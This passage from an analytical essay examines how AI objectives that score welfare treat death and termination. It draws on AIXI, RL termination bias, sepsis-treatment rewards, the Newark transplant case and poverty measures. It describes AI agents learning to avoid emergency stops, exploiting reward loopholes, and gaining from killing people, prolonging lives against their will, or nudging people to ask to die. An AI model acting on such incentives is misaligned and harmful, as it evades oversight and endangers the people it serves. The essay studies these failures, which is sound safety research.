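A third difference is that AIXI can't observe its own death, while an AI that watches over people can see them die. AIXI doesn't know its environment at the start, and each time it survives a risk it becomes more confident that the environment is safe. Only its own death would be decisive evidence of danger. Martin and colleagues proved that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying, given the actions it actually takes, tends to zero even in a dangerous environment. An AI that watches over people could learn to predict quite accurately which actions kill them, so the value it puts on their deaths matters more.

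### Death or ignorance?

In December 2025, Wyeth and Hutter's *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* extended AIXI from rewards to a much wider class of utility functions. If missing probability means death, designers must then assign a utility to every history that breaks off, a choice that is only implicit in the reward version. Zero is one option among many. But Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that missing probability tends to match the chance of death, and they propose that one could equally treat it as ignorance about what comes next.

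An agent can act under this ignorance by assuming the worst. It considers every way of filling in the missing probability and uses the one that gives the lowest expected utility. If rewards are never negative and can be 0, the worst continuation is a reward of 0 forever, so the result is the same as when death counts as zero. If some rewards are negative, the two interpretations give different results.

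We can compare them using one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples. A safe action earns 1 at every step. A risky action earns 2, but each time it has a 50% chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. The steps have weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The table adds the assumption that the lowest possible reward is 0, then subtracts a constant from every reward.

| Subtracted from every reward | Always safe | Always risky, death as zero | Always risky, ignorance |
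|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.37 | −0.23 |
| 3 | −2 | −0.33 | −2.33 |

When death counts as zero, the agent switches from the safe action to the risky one once more than 0.5 is subtracted from every reward. Subtracting 0.9 therefore makes it choose the risky action, although both actions still earn positive rewards. An agent can become reckless even with positive rewards if the safe option is worth little compared with the risky one. Under the ignorance interpretation, the agent always chooses the safe action, because the assumed worst case moves down along with everything else.

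That protection depends on how bad the worst case is. In the original example no reward is below 1, so the agent assumes it will keep receiving at least 1 whatever happens. The risky policy is then worth 1.33 and beats the safe one. Wyeth and Hutter also say that ignorance does not by itself justify pessimism.

For human welfare, the ignorance interpretation makes sense for a person who has disappeared from the AI's records and may still be alive, but not for Cal if the AI knows he is dead.

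### The same fault in trained agents

Engineers have met this problem in much simpler systems. Most training tasks come in episodes, which end when a robot falls over, finishes its job or runs out of time. According to *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward* (2023), the standard practice is to treat everything after the end as worth zero. This makes ending look too bad if all rewards are positive and too good if they are all negative. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) includes a simulated pendulum that drifts into ending the episode because this stops penalties from accumulating.

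People who write rewards by hand can see whether those rewards are positive. In imitation learning, a program learns its rewards from an expert's demonstrations, so the bias is easier to miss. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) found it in several popular methods. These methods train a second program, the discriminator, to estimate the probability *D* that an action came from the expert, and they reward the learner more when *D* is higher. One common reward formula, −log(1 − *D*), is never negative, and another, log *D*, is never positive. In both cases the state after the episode is worth zero by default.

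In their smallest example, the expert moves from a first state to a second and then to the goal, where the episode ends. Under the positive formula with a fully trained discriminator, the first move earns about 0.30 and the last about 0.48, while stepping back from the second state earns almost nothing. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, the expert's route earns about 0.77 in total. A learner that steps back once, repeats the first move and then finishes earns about 1.06, so it gets more reward by delaying the goal.

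Kostrikov and colleagues then replaced the discriminator with a constant 0.5, which contains no information about the expert. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that has to keep hopping, the learner still reached about a third of the expert's score, because a constant positive reward was enough to teach it to stay up. The same reward formula failed completely on a robot arm that had to reach for a block as fast as possible, even with 600 human demonstrations. They fixed this by adding an absorbing state after the end of each episode and letting the discriminator learn a reward for being in it, and the arm then learned quickly.

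Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, called the two errors survival bias and termination bias, and found a weakness in the fix. They tested the fix on small grid worlds. In Empty and DoorKey, an episode ends only when the agent reaches the goal or runs out of time. In GoToDoor, opening any of four doors ends the episode, but only the red one counts as success.

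| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always positive | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Always negative | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Learned reward for the absorbing state | 100% | 83% | 26% |
| Positive or negative | 100% | 100% | 97% |

The agent can't work out which door to open from a single learned value for every ending. The formula in the last row, log *D* − log(1 − *D*), works better because its reward can be positive for expert-like moves and negative for the rest. Jena and colleagues used their own version of the learned-reward method, so the original may have done better than the third row shows. Still, a single value for every death would also be a weakness when applied to people, because it can't distinguish a death that someone wants from one that they would do anything to avoid.

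The problem has recurred. *DERAIL* (2020) introduced a pair of diagnostic tests, one with every reward set to +1 and the other with every reward set to −1, so that a biased method does well on one and badly on the other. *LS-IQ* (Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues, 2023) found the zero assumption in IQ-Learn, then the leading method of its kind, and replaced the zero with *r*/(1 − *γ*), the value of receiving a reward *r* forever with discount factor *γ*. In a toy task where a moving point had to reach a green area without entering a red one, the new version succeeded and IQ-Learn did not do so consistently.

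By 2026 engineers were using the bias on purpose. *HuMBLE* (2026), on robot locomotion, adds a constant bonus at every step to discourage the robot from ending episodes early. *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* (Scherer, Watson and colleagues, 2026) instead gives its comparison methods a reward of −1 at every step, because the aim is to finish quickly.

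Assigning zero value to everything after an episode ends can distort what an AI learns, even when the designer adds no extra reward. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) reports training runs on Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task, in which the extra reward was always 0 and the lander should have kept its old behaviour. Emergency stops ended some episodes, and the lander learned to avoid the stops instead of landing, so its success rate collapsed. The remedy is to treat a stop as an interruption in the data and still count the estimated value of the future after it. A welfare-maximizing AI would similarly need to distinguish people who have died from people it has merely stopped observing.

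### When a teammate dies

A different problem arises when agents share a reward but can leave the game at different times, which Cohen, Teng and colleagues (2021) studied in *On the Use and Misuse of Absorbing States in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*. In their Dungeon Escape task, one agent has to run into a dragon, which removes both and leaves a key that the others need to get out. The sacrifice earns the team a reward, but the agent that made it is no longer there to receive it. Agents trained separately escaped about half the time, when one hit the dragon by accident, and they gradually learned to avoid it.

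The usual solution is to keep each dead agent in an absorbing state until the whole team finishes, so that the agent can still receive credit. This works, but it slows learning. To see why, Cohen and colleagues trained a network to average up to ten numbers between 0.25 and 0.75, with a filler value in the empty places. Training took longer when there were more fillers. A filler of 0 was usable, but one of 0.4 was not, because the network couldn't distinguish it from the numbers it was supposed to average. Broome's non-numerical symbol prevents this confusion.

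Their own design feeds only the active agents into the network that estimates the team's future reward. Across ten training runs, it did much better than the absorbing-state version on the two tasks in which agents could die or appear. *Merging model-based control with multi-agent reinforcement learning for multi-agent cooperative teaming strategies* (2026) keeps the filler, replacing a dead agent's observations with zeros, but adds a flag that marks the agent as inactive. The flag prevents confusion about which agents are dead, but it doesn't determine what value the objective should give to a death.

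### Where should zero be?

If death counts as zero, an objective that simply adds up welfare must set zero at the level where living on is neither better nor worse than being dead. Health economists need the same level to compare treatments that lengthen life with treatments that improve it. Their usual unit, the quality-adjusted life year, multiplies time spent in a health state by that state's value, on a scale where full health is 1 and being dead is 0. States that people consider worse than being dead can have negative values.

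One way to value a health state is to offer people imaginary trades. In a British study from the 1990s, people who thought a state was worse than being dead chose between dying at once and living ten more years, with some years in that state and the rest in full health. Suppose someone finds dying at once exactly as good as 4 years in the state and 6 healthy years. If dying at once is worth 0 and a healthy year is worth 1, then 4*v* + 6 = 0, and the state's value *v* is −1.5. Some raw values were as low as −39, so the researchers rescaled them so that none could fall below −1, which turns −1.5 into −0.6.

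Rescaling would change an AI's choices. At −0.6, the same ten years are worth 3.6 instead of 0, so the AI would count it as a loss if the person died at once, although the person was indifferent between the two. This error favours keeping people alive, but the AI would still have an incentive to kill because values can still be negative. Dolan's *Modeling Valuations for EuroQol Health States* (1997), which used these interviews, gives the worst state on the questionnaire a value of −0.594. An AI told only to maximize quality-adjusted life years would gain 0.594 for each year of life it took from a patient in that state. Health services mostly use the scale to choose between treatments, and laws on killing and consent limit how they may act on a negative value.

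The values given to health states are also averages, and individuals disagree. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, cite a study of seriously ill hospital patients, most of whom considered incontinence, dependence on a feeding tube or being unable to get out of bed worse than death. Many people live with these conditions and want to go on living. Sotala and Gloor point out that the patients had not necessarily experienced the conditions they were judging. They regard voluntary euthanasia as firmer evidence that some states are worse than death, at least for those who choose to die. But that is evidence about the people who made the choice, and an AI that applied it to everyone with the same diagnosis would kill people who want to live.

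Setting zero too high rewards the AI for killing people whose lives are good for them, while setting it too low rewards the AI for prolonging lives that are bad for the people living them. The first mistake seems worse when the AI is unsure, because someone kept alive can still ask to die later. This is a reason to set zero below one's best estimate when deciding whether to end a life, though the same number may be a poor guide to whether to start one.

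### The objection from painless destruction

On some views, zero is the highest possible welfare. Sotala and Gloor describe one, with roots in Epicureanism and Buddhism, on which happiness is the absence of suffering and pleasure is good only because it keeps suffering away. A perfectly contented person has a welfare of zero, and everyone else has less. If the dead also count as zero, no living person can have a higher welfare than the dead.

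*Negative Utilitarianism* (1958), R. N. Smart's short reply to Karl Popper, contains the best-known objection to minimizing suffering alone. Popper had argued that the urgent moral task is to minimize suffering rather than to maximize happiness. Smart imagined a ruler with a weapon that could destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. People who survive will certainly suffer to some extent, so a ruler whose only duty was to minimize suffering would have to use the weapon, and Smart thought this would plainly be wicked.

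The case has the same structure as the theorem about negative rewards, with a population in place of the agent. It holds even if nobody has a terrible life. If Ana, Ben and Cal are delighted with their lives apart from one headache a year, their score is still below zero, and killing them all painlessly raises it to zero.

Popper listed minimizing suffering alongside other principles, including tolerance and resistance to tyranny, and these could forbid using the weapon. This defends Popper's view, but it doesn't help with an AI whose only objective is to minimize suffering. Another response is to hold that happiness can outweigh milder suffering but not suffering as bad as torture. Headaches then no longer justify killing anyone. But a large population with a long future will almost certainly include some people who suffer that badly, so an empty world still counts as better.

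A third response is to count being killed against one's wishes as bad in itself. This gives up the zero rule, because such a death then has negative value. Penalties for death also create other incentives.

In *The World Destruction Argument* (2021), Simon Knutsson replies that Smart's case gives people no reason to prefer the total view, because that view faces objections at least as strong. The total view implies, for instance, that killing everyone would be right if happier beings took their place. It also favours painless extinction if the future would otherwise contain more suffering than happiness. Knutsson seems right that Smart's case can't settle the choice between the two theories. This means that switching an AI's objective from minimizing suffering to maximizing total welfare would not make the zero rule safe.

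Minimizing suffering and the total view differ in how much suffering it takes before extinction scores higher than survival. Sotala and Gloor use a simple calculation in which a mostly happy life counts as +1, a mostly unhappy one as −1 and never existing as 0. Take ten people, six happy and four unhappy, and suppose the numbers describe the lives they still have ahead of them. Minimizing suffering favours killing all ten. The total is 2, so the total view favours leaving them alive if the only alternative is killing everyone. But an AI that can choose whom to kill could raise the total to 6 by killing only the four unhappy people.

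## What happens when death carries a large penalty?

An obvious way to stop an AI from gaining when unhappy people die is to give death a negative value. A designer can use a one-off penalty, which subtracts an amount *K* when a person dies, or the floor rule, which subtracts a fixed amount in every period after the death, such as 10 a year. The two rules give an AI different reasons to prolong lives, and both change which births it favours.

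### One charge, or one every year

Suppose Cal is going to die soon and the AI can only postpone his death by a year. If he dies now, the score falls by *K*. If he lives another year at welfare *w*, the score gains *w* and loses *K* a year later. With a discount factor *g*, that later loss counts as only *gK* today, so delay pays when

*w* − *gK* > −*K*, which is the same as *w* > −*K*(1 − *g*).

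If *K* is 100 and *g* is 0.97, delaying Cal's death by a year reduces the discounted penalty from 100 to 97, so the AI gains by keeping him alive whenever his welfare is above −3. The same calculation applies each year, so the AI will keep postponing his death for as long as it can.

Without discounting, *g* is 1 and the threshold rises to 0. Cal will die at some point whatever the AI does, so the penalty of 100 is subtracted in every outcome and cancels out. It therefore gives the AI no reason to delay his death or to avoid killing him. If all of Cal's remaining years would be at −3, the AI gains by killing him today, as it would under the zero rule.

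A floor works differently, because each year that Cal lives at *w* replaces a year in which he would be dead and counted at −10. The AI therefore keeps alive anyone whose welfare is above −10, whether or not it discounts. With *g* at 0.97, a one-off penalty of 100 is equivalent to a penalty of 3 a year forever, while a floor of −10 is equivalent to a one-off penalty of about 333.

The floor protects Cal from being killed when his welfare is −3. But if a painful illness lowers his welfare to −8, the AI gains 2 for every year it keeps him alive, so it has a reason to overrule him if he refuses treatment.

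People with good lives also lose some freedom. Suppose Ben's welfare is 5 and he has 40 years ahead of him. Riding a motorcycle this year would add 0.3 to his welfare and 1 in 1,000 to his chance of dying. Under the zero rule, his death counts as a loss of 200, so the risk is an expected loss of 0.2 and the AI lets him ride. Under the floor, each lost year counts as a loss of 15, so his death counts as a loss of 600. The expected loss is then 0.6, and the AI stops him.

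### A penalty with a deadline

Many real targets count deaths only up to a certain date. If the AI loses 100 when Cal dies within a year and nothing when he dies later, it can avoid the penalty entirely by keeping him alive until the deadline. Even without discounting, keeping him alive for the full year is a gain if his welfare for that year is above −100. With a month to go, it is a gain if his welfare is above −1,200 a year. After the deadline, the penalty no longer applies, so keeping him alive is a gain only if his welfare is above 0.

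In October 2019, ProPublica reported that doctors at Newark Beth Israel Medical Center in New Jersey had treated transplant patients with a one-year deadline in mind. US regulators judged transplant programmes partly on the share of patients still alive a year after surgery, and a programme that fell too far below its expected rate could lose its federal funding. The national one-year survival rate for heart transplants was 91.5%. Of the 38 people who received hearts at Newark in 2018, six died within a year, so the programme's survival rate was 84.2%, and one more death would have cut it to 81.6%.

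Darryl Young, a 61-year-old Navy veteran, was likely to be the seventh. He suffered brain damage during his transplant in September 2018 and never woke up. ProPublica obtained recordings of staff meetings at which doctors discussed him. In April 2019 the programme's director, Mark Zucker, said, "Need to keep him alive till June 30 at a minimum," referring to the date of the next national report on survival. Zucker also cautioned staff against offering Young's family comfort care until September, a year after the operation. On another recording, a surgeon recalled a lung patient who stayed in the hospital until day 366, left for rehabilitation and died that day.

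Zucker called the plan unethical but practical, because a programme that regulators shut down can't save anybody. This argument has some merit, since future patients might have died for lack of a transplant if one more death really would have closed the programme. But that danger came from the target, which did not include Young's welfare or what he would have wanted.

The hospital replied that excerpts from long medical discussions, taken out of context, may distort their intent, and that the programme had met or exceeded regulatory guidelines. Federal inspectors reported in December 2019 that the programme had put patients in "immediate jeopardy", their most serious level of violation, because it repeatedly failed to fix mistakes after operations went wrong. According to ProPublica, the inspectors also found no evidence that doctors had told Young's next of kin how poor his prognosis was.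 The hospital disputed some of the findings, said its records showed repeated communication with the family, and made changes that got the designation lifted. The evidence about motive comes mainly from the recordings and from staff, since the inspectors' findings, as ProPublica described them, were about safety and patients' rights. Young died in September 2022, and his sister has since sued the hospital for malpractice.

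### Survival rewards in intensive care

Researchers use similar targets to train AI systems that recommend treatment for sepsis, a severe infection with organ failure. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues, 2017) describes a program, trained on the records of 17,898 patients, that chooses doses of intravenous fluid and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, every four hours. The program receives +15 if the patient survives intensive care and −15 if the patient dies. It also receives small rewards or penalties for changes in blood lactate and in a 0-to-24 organ failure score.

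Raghu and colleagues kept these smaller rewards low so that they wouldn't outweigh the final one. Leaving discounting aside, raising the chance of survival by one percentage point is worth 0.3. The largest possible improvement in the organ-failure score, from 24 to 0, is worth 3, the same as ten percentage points of survival. The reward has no term for pain or for life after discharge, so the program would receive the same +15 for a patient who left intensive care in Young's condition as for one who recovered fully.

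The lactate reward also has a loophole. The formula caps the reward at 2 per step in either direction, so if lactate jumps by 4 units in one step, the program loses about 2. If lactate then falls by 1 unit in each of the next four steps, the program gains about 6.1 in total. The patient's lactate is back where it started, and the program is about 4 ahead. The paper doesn't report that the program learned to do this, but the loophole shows how rewarding improvement can favour a longer illness.

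The best-known system of this kind, the AI Clinician, assigns +100 to survival and −100 to death. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care*, tested it on the records of 79,073 admissions. On that scale, they estimated the median value of the doctors' decisions at 56.9 and the AI's at 84.5. Mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors had happened to give doses close to the AI's suggestions.

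The training data excluded patients whose doctors had withdrawn treatment, because those doctors were no longer trying to maximize survival and the AI would have learned the wrong lesson from their decisions. This makes sense if survival is the goal, but it also means the AI had few examples, if any, of doctors reasonably deciding to stop treatment.

Researchers disagree about how much these results show. Neither program treated anyone in these studies, so both sets of results are estimates from old records. Raghu and colleagues found low mortality among moderately ill patients where doctors' doses matched their program's. They did not find this among the sickest patients, and they warned that their estimate of the program's value might be unreliable. *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019), which Komorowski co-authored, gives two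 general reasons for caution. First, sicker patients may get fluids earlier and still do worse, which can make the fluids look harmful. Second, a record helps to test a new policy only where the doctor's choices match the policy's. In one group of 3,855 patients, this left the equivalent of a few dozen patients. The paper also warns that simple rewards can backfire, for instance if an AI rewarded only for blood pressure gives harmful doses of vasopressors.

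Researchers also disagree about whether death needs a negative reward. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) uses +100 for survival and 0 for death. Without discounting or other rewards, this favours the same treatments as +100 and −100, because every patient either survives or dies, so both versions maximize the chance of survival.

Discounting rewards an AI for postponing death when death carries a penalty, but not when death is worth 0. The AI Clinician uses a discount factor of 0.99 per four-hour step, so postponing a certain death by a day raises its score from −100 to about −94. With one-hour steps and the same factor, the score would rise to about −79. A technical choice about step length can therefore more than triple the reward for prolonging a dying patient's life.

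Later work has moved partly away from survival as the only goal. Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *medR*, argue that maximizing survival alone may move patients away from wellbeing. They also found signs that combining a survival reward with rewards for stability can teach a program to hold patients in a safe state without helping them improve. Their own reward gives credit for improvement, loses value over time to discourage needlessly long stays, and leaves death out, using stable vital signs and test results as a stand-in for survival. In sepsis, their best program matched the choices of surviving patients' doctors 27.7% of the time, against 25.4% for one trained on rewards of +100 and −100. Its estimated value was much higher, but that comparison used a reward written by a language model, so it is weak evidence that patients would do better.

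Xu and colleagues count only deaths that occur before discharge from intensive care. They argue that if the AI is penalized for a death 60 days after discharge, it may learn that discharging patients is a mistake. Newark's doctors responded similarly to their one-year target. However, stopping the count at discharge creates the opposite problem, because a patient who dies the day after leaving counts as a success.

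Other researchers have kept the old numbers. *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (2026) gives +15 for survival and −15 for death, and subtracts 10 for breaking treatment guidelines. Ignoring its other rewards and limits, breaking the guidelines increases the expected reward if it raises the chance of survival by more than 33 percentage points. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) instead uses a reward learned from clinicians' notes. Such a reward could in principle reflect more of what matters to a patient than whether they lived.

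### How a penalty for death affects births

Unlike sepsis programs, transplant centres choose their patients, and according to ProPublica some have protected their survival rates by turning away people they considered too sick. Patients who never have the operation aren't counted in the deaths that follow it. An AI that influences births can similarly avoid penalties for deaths by preventing people from being born.

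Suppose a child would live for 80 years at a welfare of 1, a modest life but one worth living. With a one-off penalty of 100 at death and no discounting, the child adds 80 − 100 = −20 to the total, so the AI gains by preventing the birth. The penalty acts as a critical level of 100 for the whole life. Discounting at 0.97 a year reverses the result, because the penalty is 80 years away.

| One-off penalty of 100 | No discounting | Discount factor of 0.97 |
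|---|---|---|
| Welfare above which delaying a certain death pays | 0 | −3 |
| Value of a new 80-year life at welfare 1 | −20 | +21.7 |
| Welfare a new 80-year life needs to count as a gain | 1.25 | 0.29 |
| Welfare a new 40-year life needs to count as a gain | 2.5 | 1.26 |

If an AI doesn't discount the future, a large penalty for death gives it no reason to prolong a bad life but leads it to prevent many births that would be good for the child. The penalty is then almost useless for its original purpose, because it affects only people who don't exist yet. Discounting allows more of those births but makes the AI prolong some bad lives.

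A floor makes births look even worse if the AI counts the dead at −10 a year and the unborn at 0. Suppose the AI plans 200 years ahead without discounting, and a child born now would live 80 years at 8 a year, as good a life as Ana's. The child's life would add 640 and the 120 years after death would subtract 1,200, for a total of −560, so the AI would prevent the birth.

The designer could assign the unborn the same floor, so that a possible child counts as −10 for each year it remains unborn. Preventing the birth then avoids no penalty, but creating a life at −9 counts as a gain of 1 a year. If the AI could either raise Ana's welfare by 5 or create a person who lives at −4, it would create the miserable person, because going from −10 to −4 is a gain of 6.

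A number in between doesn't solve this, because the right number for the unborn would depend on how long each of them would have lived. In the 200-year plan, counting the unborn at −6 a year makes an 80-year life at 0 a year neither a gain nor a loss, which seems right. But a 40-year life then counts as a gain only above 10, while a 120-year life counts as a gain even at −3.

### Why have a penalty at all?

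Most people want to go on living, including many whose lives look bad to others, so an AI that leans heavily towards keeping people alive will usually do what they want. A penalty also protects people from the AI's mistakes. Suppose Cal's true welfare is 2, and the AI's estimates of it have random errors with a standard deviation of 3. If the AI treats its estimate as a forecast for the rest of his life and acts on it, the table gives the chance that it will wrongly conclude he is better off dead.

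| Line below which death raises the score | One estimate | At least one of 40 yearly estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (zero rule) | 25% | almost 100% |
| −3 (penalty of 100, discounted at 0.97) | 5% | 86% |
| −10 (floor) | 0.003% | 0.1% |

The second column assumes that each year's error is independent, which exaggerates the danger if the AI keeps making the same mistake about Cal. But an AI that reconsiders every year has many chances to be wrong, and acting on one error is enough to kill Cal. I think this is a strong argument for a low floor when the AI is deciding whether to kill someone.

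The argument is weaker when the question is whether to keep someone alive, because the same penalty rewards the AI for prolonging Cal's life against his will. If his true welfare is −8 and he wants to die, a single estimate with the same errors puts him above the floor three times out of four. To treat the two cases differently, the AI needs something besides a penalty for death, such as a ban on killing or a rule about consent.

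### Letting people decide for themselves

One fix is to keep the penalty but let people who can understand and weigh the decision choose whether to keep living. This is close to existing medical ethics. For example, the American Medical Association's code accepts withdrawing treatment that no longer serves a patient's goals.

A death that someone has asked for is difficult to score. Suppose Cal's welfare is −6 and the floor is −10. If Cal asks to die, the AI must respect his request, but it can influence whether he asks.

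| Yearly score for a requested death | If Cal lives on | If he asks to die and does | What the AI gains from |
|---|---|---|---|
| The floor still applies | −6 | −10 | discouraging the request |
| The request cancels the floor | −6 | 0 | encouraging the request |
| The death counts at the welfare he would have had | −6 | −6 | neither |

Young's case resembles the first row. He had named his sister Andrea to make decisions if he couldn't, so someone had the authority to stop treatment. "We haven't refused anything they've asked," Zucker said at the April meeting, adding that the team just hadn't raised the option. Andrea said that nobody consulted her about her brother's future care until ten months after the operation, and that even then the doctor didn't go into detail about the prognosis or the options. Her right to decide gave her little protection because the people with a reason to keep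 him alive also controlled what she knew.

The second row may be more dangerous, because an AI that gains 6 a year when Cal asks to die has a reason to make him feel like a burden or to describe his prospects as worse than they are.

The third row removes both incentives for Cal's own score, but other people's welfare can bring them back. Intensive care in the US typically costs more than $3,000 a day, and if the AI could spend that money on other patients, it would again gain from a request to die. The AI also has no reason to tell Cal about his options, so the designer would have to separately require it to inform him honestly.

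Competence isn't enough if the person doesn't know why something is happening. Yosry Awad, another Newark heart patient, wanted to go home for a holiday weekend in May 2019. According to three people familiar with his case, he no longer had a medical reason to stay, but his record noted that he would remain "to hit his one year anniversary". Awad believed the hospital was keeping him because of his blood pressure, and said he was grateful for his new heart. A rule about wishes to die would not have helped him, because he wanted to live but didn't want to stay in the hospital.

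Many people also leave no clear instructions. The Newark hospital didn't require people awaiting surgery to say what they would want if they became incapacitated, and Young hadn't said. Andrey Jurtschenko, who suffered brain damage during his own transplant there, had told his children that he didn't want to be a burden. They said staff at first rebuffed their request for a do-not-resuscitate order, which they obtained more than a month after his surgery. The hospital said the delay did not change his outcome.

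The AI has to rely on a relative's judgment or the designer's number for infants and for adults who lost the ability to decide before anyone asked them. Possible children have no wishes to consult, so the child who would live 80 years at a welfare of 1 still counts as −20.

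## How could the dead stay in the count?

Penalties for death are meant to make up for the fact that a dead person stops contributing to the score. Whole-life scoring doesn't need a penalty, because it gives each person who ever lives one value for their entire life and keeps that value in the score after they die. An AI that kills someone can change that person's value, but it can't remove them from the count.

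### One entry per life

Suppose Cal is 30 and his life so far has been bad, at −3 a year, for a total of −90. He has 20 years ahead of him at 2 a year. His whole life is worth −50 if he lives those years and −90 if the AI kills him today. An AI that still counts him after his death therefore scores higher if he lives, even though his life is bad on balance either way. If the AI dropped the dead from its sum, killing him would replace −50 with nothing and raise the sum by 50.

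If Cal's life so far is worth *B* and the rest of it would be worth *F*, his death changes his entry from *B* + *F* to *B*. The loss is *F*, however happy Ana and Ben are. An average over everyone who ever lives divides that loss by the number of people but doesn't change its sign. Applying a concave function to each person's entry doesn't change the sign either, but it makes the size of the loss depend on the past. If Ana's life so far is worth 320, Cal's is worth 80 and each has 80 to come, then with square roots Ana's death lowers the total by 2.11 and Cal's lowers it by 3.70, so an AI that could save only one of them would save Cal.

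The minimum fails here too. Someone in history has already had the worst life so far, perhaps a child who died in agony thousands of years ago, and nothing can now improve it. The lowest value on the list therefore can't rise, so the AI has no reason to keep Ana, Ben or Cal alive unless one of them would otherwise end up with an even worse life.

If Cal instead has ten years ahead of him at −3 each, *F* is −30 and the AI scores higher if he dies now. Grill (2023), in *The Sum of Averages*, finds it quite intuitive that an early death makes things better in such a case, but adds that this doesn't mean anyone should cause the death. An AI that only maximizes its score can't separate those two judgments, so whole-life scoring still gives it a reason to kill people whose futures it predicts will be bad, even when the prediction is wrong. Whole-life scoring also leaves open whether adding a new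 person should raise the score.

### Is death bad for the person who dies?

Whole-life scoring fits the deprivation account, which holds that death is bad for people because of the good life they miss. The philosopher Thomas Nagel defended this account in his 1970 essay *Death*. The account explains why the poet Keats's death in his twenties seems more tragic than Tolstoy's at 82. In the notation above, Cal loses *F*.

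Epicurus denied that there is any such loss. He argued that all good and bad lies in sensation, and that death is nothing to us because we and our deaths never exist at the same time. Nagel replied with cases of people who suffer misfortunes they don't feel, such as a man whose friends betray him behind his back, and an intelligent adult whom a brain injury reduces to the condition of a contented infant. These cases convince me that a misfortune doesn't have to be felt, but an Epicurean can point out that both victims still exist. Nagel answered that some misfortunes consist in the difference between the life someone had and the life they could have had, and have no particular date.

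An AI's designer may not have to settle this. Whole-life scoring compares how much good people's lives contain, so it can rank a 50-year life below an 80-year one without identifying a moment at which the dead person is worse off. Epicurus also held that unlimited time contains no more pleasure than limited time for someone who understands pleasure correctly, and this doctrine would make more difference. If it is true, *F* is zero for anyone who has reached tranquillity, and killing them painlessly would not lower the AI's score.

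The Roman poet Lucretius added that nobody minds the eternity before their birth, so nobody should mind the one after their death. Nagel answered that Cal could have lived longer but couldn't have been born much earlier, because anyone born then would have been someone else. If this is right, Cal can lose something by dying early but not by being born late, which is one reason to treat the dead and the unborn differently.

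A designer could also apply the deprivation account more literally, by subtracting at each death whatever the person would otherwise have enjoyed. An AI could easily exploit this by first giving Cal a disease that would kill him within a month, since killing him would then deprive him of only a month. Under whole-life scoring, the AI gains nothing by doing this, because Cal ends up with the same short life.

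### Why poverty falls when poor people die

Economists have also tried to keep the dead in the count, because the usual poverty rate covers only living people and so falls when a poor person dies. Kanbur and Mukherjee do this by choosing a normative lifespan *L* of around 80 years and including everyone born within the last *L* years, alive or not. This avoids making deaths in the Middle Ages part of today's poverty. In their simplest model, each income position always has one living occupant, and a newcomer takes over when that person dies. If people in position *i* have income *yᵢ* and live *lᵢ* years, the adjusted index is

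P = (1/N) Σ I(L/lᵢ) × ((z − yᵢ)/z)^α

The sum runs over the poor positions, *z* is the poverty line, and N is the size of the enlarged population. The function *I* rounds up to a whole number. A higher *α* gives more weight to deep poverty, and an *α* of 0 gives a head count. Suppose there is one poor position, whose occupants live 40 years, and one non-poor position, whose occupants live 80. The ordinary poverty rate is 50%. With *L* at 80, the poor position counts twice, so the adjusted rate is 67%.

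In a fuller version, people who die before *L* get a proxy income for the years they missed. A poor person's early death leaves measured poverty unchanged if the proxy equals their past income, and increases it if the proxy is lower. Kanbur and Mukherjee compare two populations with a normative lifespan of 100 years and a proxy income of zero. In one, 20% of people are poor and live 50 years, missing half of the normative lifespan, so the index is 20% × 0.5 = 10%. In the other, only 15% are poor, but the index is higher, at 15% × 0.7 = 10.5%, because they live only 30 years.

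This works for comparing countries, but it would be a dangerous objective for an AI. Kanbur and Mukherjee require that people who were never poor get a proxy income above the poverty line, so killing them would not worsen the AI's score. It could even improve it. If Ben has never been poor but will fall into poverty at 65, killing him at 64 means he will always count as non-poor. In *Measuring Poverty Without The Mortality Paradox*, Lefebvre, Pestieau and Ponthiere (2012) prove that, when applied to head counts, the method makes measured poverty independent of death rates only if people's incomes don't change over their lives.

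### What income should a dead person have?

Lefebvre and colleagues propose assigning everyone who dies prematurely, rich or poor, a *welfare-neutral income*, at which a person would be indifferent between living another period and dying. The adjusted poverty rate in old age is then (*S* + *D*)/*C*, where *S* is the number of poor survivors in a cohort, *D* is the number of prematurely dead people whose assigned income is below the poverty line, and *C* is the size of the original cohort.

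They tried this on Belgian data for 2006. They estimated how many more people would have been alive if everyone had the life expectancy of the richest group in Flanders, and counted those people as missing. Using a standard formula for the value of income, they put the welfare-neutral income at 284 euros a year. That is below the poverty line of 10,236 euros, so every missing person counts as poor.

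| Poverty rate at age 60 and over | Living people only | Missing people at their past income | Missing people at 284 euros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | 20.8% | 21.7% | 29.0% |
| Men in Wallonia | 18.9% | 20.1% | 31.9% |
| Women in Wallonia | 21.6% | 22.3% | 29.4% |

Most of the increase comes from treating an early death as a form of poverty, rather than from adding back the poor people who died. Treating early death this way also reverses the comparison between men and women in Wallonia, because the men die younger.

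The choice of measure could change what a government or an AI does. Lefebvre and colleagues compare giving cash to poor old people with giving free health care to people on low incomes. The health care looks bad under the ordinary poverty rate because it keeps more poor people alive into old age, but it looks good under the adjusted rate because it prevents premature deaths.

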